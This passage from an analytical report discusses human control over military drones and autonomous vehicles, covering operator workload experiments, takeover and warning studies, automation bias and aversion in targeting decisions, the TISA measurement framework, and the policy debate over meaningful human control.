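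FKIE uses miniature vehicles and drones for trials outside the simulator, on a robotics test field in Wachtberg. Its *Unmanned platforms for interaction development* describes how researchers can control them from a laboratory workstation and test an interface early, under real environmental conditions, without the cost and fuel of a full-sized vehicle. FKIE has used such robots for experiments on automated convoys, but gives no results. Tests with small robots can show that a display is unreadable when the camera faces the sun, but they are less suited to showing how an operator copes inside a moving armoured vehicle.

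### The pilot experiment in Munich

Researchers at the Institute of Flight Systems at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which is separate from FKIE, tested manned-unmanned teaming with eight active German Air Force pilots in a fighter cockpit simulator. After two days of training, each pilot flew six complete missions while commanding uncrewed aircraft. The missions had three levels of difficulty, and the pilots flew each level with two different combinations of aircraft. Afterwards they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which has a maximum score of 100.

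| Mission | Uncrewed aircraft | Mean workload |
|---|---|---|
| Find mobile targets, all defences known | Combat drones | 34.3 |
| Find mobile targets, all defences known | One combat drone and a swarm | 29.5 |
| Find an urgent target, defences partly known | Combat drones | 36.5 |
| Find an urgent target, defences partly known | Combat drones and a swarm | 36.5 |
| Suppress a belt of air defences | Combat drones free to attack within an assigned area | 41.8 |
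| Suppress a belt of air defences | Combat drones and a decoy swarm | 49.0 |

The pilots completed the main task of every mission, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. In the search for an urgent target, adding a swarm of about ten aircraft more than doubled the number of vehicles but did not raise the mean workload. The pilot gave the swarm one task as if it were a single aircraft, and its members organised themselves. Workload therefore depends more on the number of units that need separate instructions than on the number of aircraft.

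In the most difficult mission, workload was lower when the combat drones could choose and attack air-defence sites by themselves within an assigned area, but three quarters of the pilots could not say afterwards how many sites there had been and of what type. The experiment does not show how much of the difference in workload came from this freedom, because the other version of the mission also added a decoy swarm. The pilots also flew no missions without uncrewed aircraft, so the ratings do not show how much work the teaming itself added.

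The Munich group also tested planning software that lets a pilot assign a task either to one aircraft or to a whole team (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021, *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*). Assigning the task to a team was faster and left less room for error, but pilots sometimes needed to instruct individual aircraft. A common workstation like the one in NIMBUS would probably need both options.

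Pilots tend to ask for more drone autonomy. For *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) showed German Air Force pilots a mock-up of a cockpit display for managing several drones. To keep their own workload down, the pilots wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible. They preferred to set general conditions, such as keeping half the drones within a certain distance of their aircraft. FKIE's survey participants also wanted more automated navigation. These preferences are a good guide to which tasks operators find tedious, but the Munich debriefings suggest that operators can be comfortable with an arrangement and still miss much of what happens.

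Researchers therefore need to test situation awareness directly. In another Munich experiment, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked pilots during the task where the aircraft under their control were, and timed how long they took to look at the right place (*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*). FKIE could ask an operator steering the underwater vehicle similar questions to find out whether they still know where the boats and the Heron are.

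## Trust, automation bias and human control

An operator who has lost track of the boats while steering the underwater vehicle can still stop them with a button, but this veto only helps if the operator knows when to use it. Suppose the software on one boat classifies a fishing vessel as suspicious and starts to follow it. The operator has 20 seconds to object, but checking the camera image takes 40. The operator will probably let the boat continue without finishing the check, and the decision will still be logged as supervised by a human.

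An operator with a veto may lack control for reasons other than a lack of time. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, collects several from the literature on autonomous weapons. Operators may be poorly trained or may not understand how the system reaches its decisions. They may overestimate its accuracy and become complacent, which is automation bias. They may also know too little about the system's surroundings to intervene correctly. Extra time does little for complacent operators because they see no reason to check the system's decisions.

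### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Frank Flemisch, now at FKIE, and several colleagues described the problem as an imbalance between four things. Ability means having the skill and the means to do a task, and the means include time, tools and staff. Authority is what an operator or a machine may do. Control means influencing a situation so that it develops as intended. Responsibility is the duty to act correctly beforehand and the accountability afterwards. The condition they propose for a sound design is:

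responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and should have authority only over what they can handle. Whoever had more control should also bear more of the responsibility. If a machine had more control, that responsibility should fall to the people and organisations behind it. The formula is a guide for designers, not a calculation. Courts sometimes divide blame into percentages after an accident, but Flemisch and his colleagues concede that responsibility can rarely be divided so precisely beforehand.

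Suppose the software reports six possible targets in two minutes and the operator needs 40 seconds to examine each. The operator may veto any of the six but has time to examine only three, so the operator's authority already exceeds their ability. If the armed forces hold the operator responsible for all six decisions, they are blaming the operator for three targets there was no time to examine. They could slow the software down, add a second operator, or make the vehicles wait whenever unexamined targets pile up. If they do none of this, whoever set the pace is responsible for the other three decisions.

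An operator can still be to blame for an earlier choice. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer et al., 2024) gives the example of a driver who is too drunk to avoid an accident but is responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would have to drive. An operator who insisted on running six drones alone is in a similar position, unlike one whose commander assigned the six drones.

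Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In HAVEit, a European project on automated driving, the car could brake by itself in an emergency that left the driver no time to react. The law required that the driver keep the authority to override it, even though the driver could no longer use that authority well. Such laws rest on the principle that the human must have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan question this principle, arguing that who should have final authority depends on the context, since people's capabilities are limited. Their argument is persuasive for emergency braking, where almost everyone wants the car to stop, but less so for weapons, where the machine's speed may be a reason to restrict it.

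The handover itself is risky because the driver may believe the automation is still steering after it has stopped. HAVEit's automation therefore withdrew only after clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel or pressure on a pedal. But hands on the wheel do not show that the driver has understood the traffic. If the driver did not respond, the car came to a safe stop.

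### Fast reactions to sudden warnings

Researchers from FKIE and RWTH Aachen University saw this problem in a driving simulator study, *Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies* (Usai, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024). The 24 participants played Tetris while the car drove itself, and each had to take over twice. At a crossing, another car took their right of way. On a motorway, a broken-down vehicle blocked the middle lane and dense traffic filled the left, so they had to stop or move to the right. The participants were in three groups, each with a different handover design.

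| Handover design | Takeovers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Automation hands over immediately after the warning | 18 | 9 |
| Automation keeps control until the driver takes over, or else brings the car to safety | 14 | 7 |
| The same, with a second warning and visual cues | 16 | 5 |

On the motorway, the visual cues included a red wall towards the left lane and a green arrow towards the right. Three participants who had these cues still steered left and crashed. Two changed lanes at once, and the third looked at the situation first. They may have missed the cues, misunderstood them or ignored them. The cues also disappeared as soon as the driver took over, so anyone who grabbed the wheel quickly had little time to see them.

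In the other study, eight people collected objects in a virtual warehouse and knew they were being timed. When they left a marked path, their view pulsed red and a warning tone sounded, but nobody had told them what this meant. They spent an average of 19.9 seconds off the path before the researchers introduced the warnings and 18.6 seconds with them, which was not a significant difference. Only three participants recognised the signals as warnings and then kept to the path. Another understood the tone but preferred to be fast.

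Usai and colleagues call these qualitative individual observations, and the groups are too small to rank the handover designs. But an operator supervising several drones is in much the same position as the Tetris players, whose attention was elsewhere until an alarm required them to act. The operator will probably react quickly to the alarm, but the reaction may be wrong. A boat that stops or a drone that circles gives the operator more time, although half of the takeovers still ended in a crash when the automation kept control until the driver was ready. The operator also has to use the time to look. Guidance that stays on the screen after the takeover might help with that, as would practice with the warnings beforehand.

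### Measuring control with TISA

TISA, the NIMBUS project's framework, stands for trust, involvement and situation awareness. Prinz and Mathew wrote the project's March 2026 conference paper on meaningful human control. Fraunhofer FKIE wants to go beyond labels such as "human in the loop" and link human control to the operator's role, the system's behaviour, and legal and safety requirements.

Each component covers something the others do not. Situation awareness gives the operator a basis for deciding. Involvement means taking part in the decision, which awareness does not guarantee. A bus passenger, for example, may understand the traffic perfectly and still have no influence on the route. Trust affects whether the operator uses, checks or overrides the automation.

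A designer would respond differently to low scores for situation awareness, involvement and trust. If situation awareness is low, the display may be hiding the relevant vehicle or showing too much else. If involvement is low, the designer could give the operator back some decisions, though this would add to the operator's workload. Low trust is harder to interpret because the software may be unreliable, in which case the distrust is justified and a more reassuring display would make matters worse. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A very high trust score can therefore be as worrying as a low one, and interpreting either requires comparing it with the system's error rate.

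FKIE proposes self-report measures for all three components and lists how reliable each measure is, for example by Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people answer related questions consistently. FKIE also marks the measures that have good validity, meaning that they measure what they should, which consistent answers alone do not guarantee. Situation awareness is especially hard to self-report because operators who have overlooked a boat do not know it. Endsley's SAGAT technique, which FKIE cites, avoids this problem by pausing a simulation and asking operators factual questions about it.

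A US Army experiment also gives a reason to be careful with self-reported trust. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports on 17 military aviators who monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time in a simulation. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others. The aviators rated their general trust in automation beforehand and their trust in this system after each five-minute trial.

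Neither rating predicted how much the aviators used the automation (all *p* > .48). They also used it about as much at 70 per cent reliability as at 90. If their trust had been calibrated, they would have used it more at 90, although five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link between stated trust and use. Still, a designer relying on the questionnaire alone would have learned little about how these aviators behaved.

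Workload was a better predictor of whether aviators would accept a prompt, and they were more likely to accept one when they rated their workload higher. This matters for FKIE's adaptive display because overloaded operators may be the most willing to accept help and the least able to check it. Using the automation improved the aviators' scores but did not make the work feel easier.

TISA would be more convincing if FKIE combined the questionnaires with a test of behaviour. In a study with the NIMBUS demonstrator, researchers could have the software occasionally give wrong recommendations and count how often operators accepted them and how often they rejected correct ones. Fuchs's experiments did not count accepted errors. Usai and colleagues observed people ignoring correct cues, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias.

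### Too much reliance, or too little

The US study *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested automation bias in 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The results below come from the easier rounds with an algorithm, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

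| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (statistical estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way, while for the public this made little difference. This is a good sign that the cadets' trust was calibrated. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain the difference between the groups, but the experiment cannot show this. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets.

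Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as aversion to algorithms, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. Their figure for aversion is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of algorithmic advice in each, which should give about 524 rounds with such advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly kept an answer that the algorithm had confirmed would then count as averse to it.

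The experiment also covered only errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. For someone watching a radar display or several drones, errors of omission may be more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system get everything right for months may therefore be more prone to this bias than a cadet in a 12-minute survey.

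Aversion to automation can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Two Israeli experiments found more aversion to AI than over-reliance on it. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and their paper, *Black Box Warfare*, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. According to its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the study used a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system and had 2,015 Israeli military personnel as participants. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary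 Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison with human officers does not show whether people approve too many of the software's proposed strikes. Participants who approved 80 per cent of the strikes that officers proposed and 70 per cent of those that software proposed would be averse to the software, but they might still be approving far too many of both. To find out, researchers would need to know which recommendations were wrong, as they did at West Point. For the same reason, an explanation that makes people approve more of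 the software's targets is an improvement only if those targets are correct.

People may also take more care in an experiment than on duty. A reader's comment below Schneier's post quotes the Israeli paper on reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, any over-reliance came from the rules, and an experiment on individual judgement would not detect it.

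Operators may also ignore the machine. The Australian Army Research Centre describes realistic simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. The results suggest that people working with an AI system do not necessarily take its information into account. When they don't, the system's accuracy has no effect on their decisions, even though they are formally assisted by AI.

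### The debate over meaningful human control

The British organisation Article 36 brought meaningful human control to the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the organisation argued in a series of papers that international law should require such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" adds a moral demand to the technical demand for effective control. Flemisch and colleagues compare a drug dealer, who may control an attack dog effectively, with a police officer who controls a well-trained police dog, and they want the police officer's kind of control.

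Governments have since used some of this psychology in policy. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges them to train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in a provisional text of May 2025. Kahn and colleagues point out that both documents focus on over-reliance, although unwarranted distrust can do as much harm.

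Critics find the concept vague, and governments word it differently. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while Britain refers to human involvement suited to the context. Such phrases can cover different weapons and situations, but they also let a government call almost any arrangement adequate. Someone has to specify how long an operator needs, what the display must show and how many errors are acceptable. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, discusses interfaces as a practical means of human control. With TISA, FKIE tries to make the concept specific enough to guide the design of those interfaces.

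Another approach spreads human control over a system's whole life. Designers decide what the operator can see, commanders decide how many vehicles one person supervises, and trainers decide whether that person has ever practised handling a failure. Much of the control is therefore established, or missing, before the operator starts work. A NATO research group spent four years working on human control along these lines. The approach realistically reflects where the important choices are made, but if dozens of people share control, it may be hard to find anyone who answers for a particular strike. The rule that responsibility must not exceed authority and ability protects the operator from unfair blame but does not ensure that anyone else accepts the blame.

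FKIE's part in the policy debate is easy to overstate. It lists the NATO group's report among the sources for NIMBUS and describes contributing its own results to NATO as an opportunity, but neither shows that NATO has adopted those results. Flemisch and colleagues do claim an influence on the widely used SAE levels of driving automation. They trace these levels to a scale derived from Flemisch's earlier comparison of automated vehicles with horses, which a rider can guide with a tight or loose rein. But that research began at NASA, and the SAE standard concerns cars.

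Shereshevsky raises a different objection, which even a precise definition of human control would not resolve. The law of war permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so. In his example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. He and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar in Jerusalem, have considered setting stricter limits on civilian harm for strikes that rely on such systems, or allowing these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and that it is unclear whether armies would destroy much less without AI. But even if operators examined each of the 50 targets carefully, understood the system and trusted it exactly as much as it deserved, the destruction could still be far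 greater than before.
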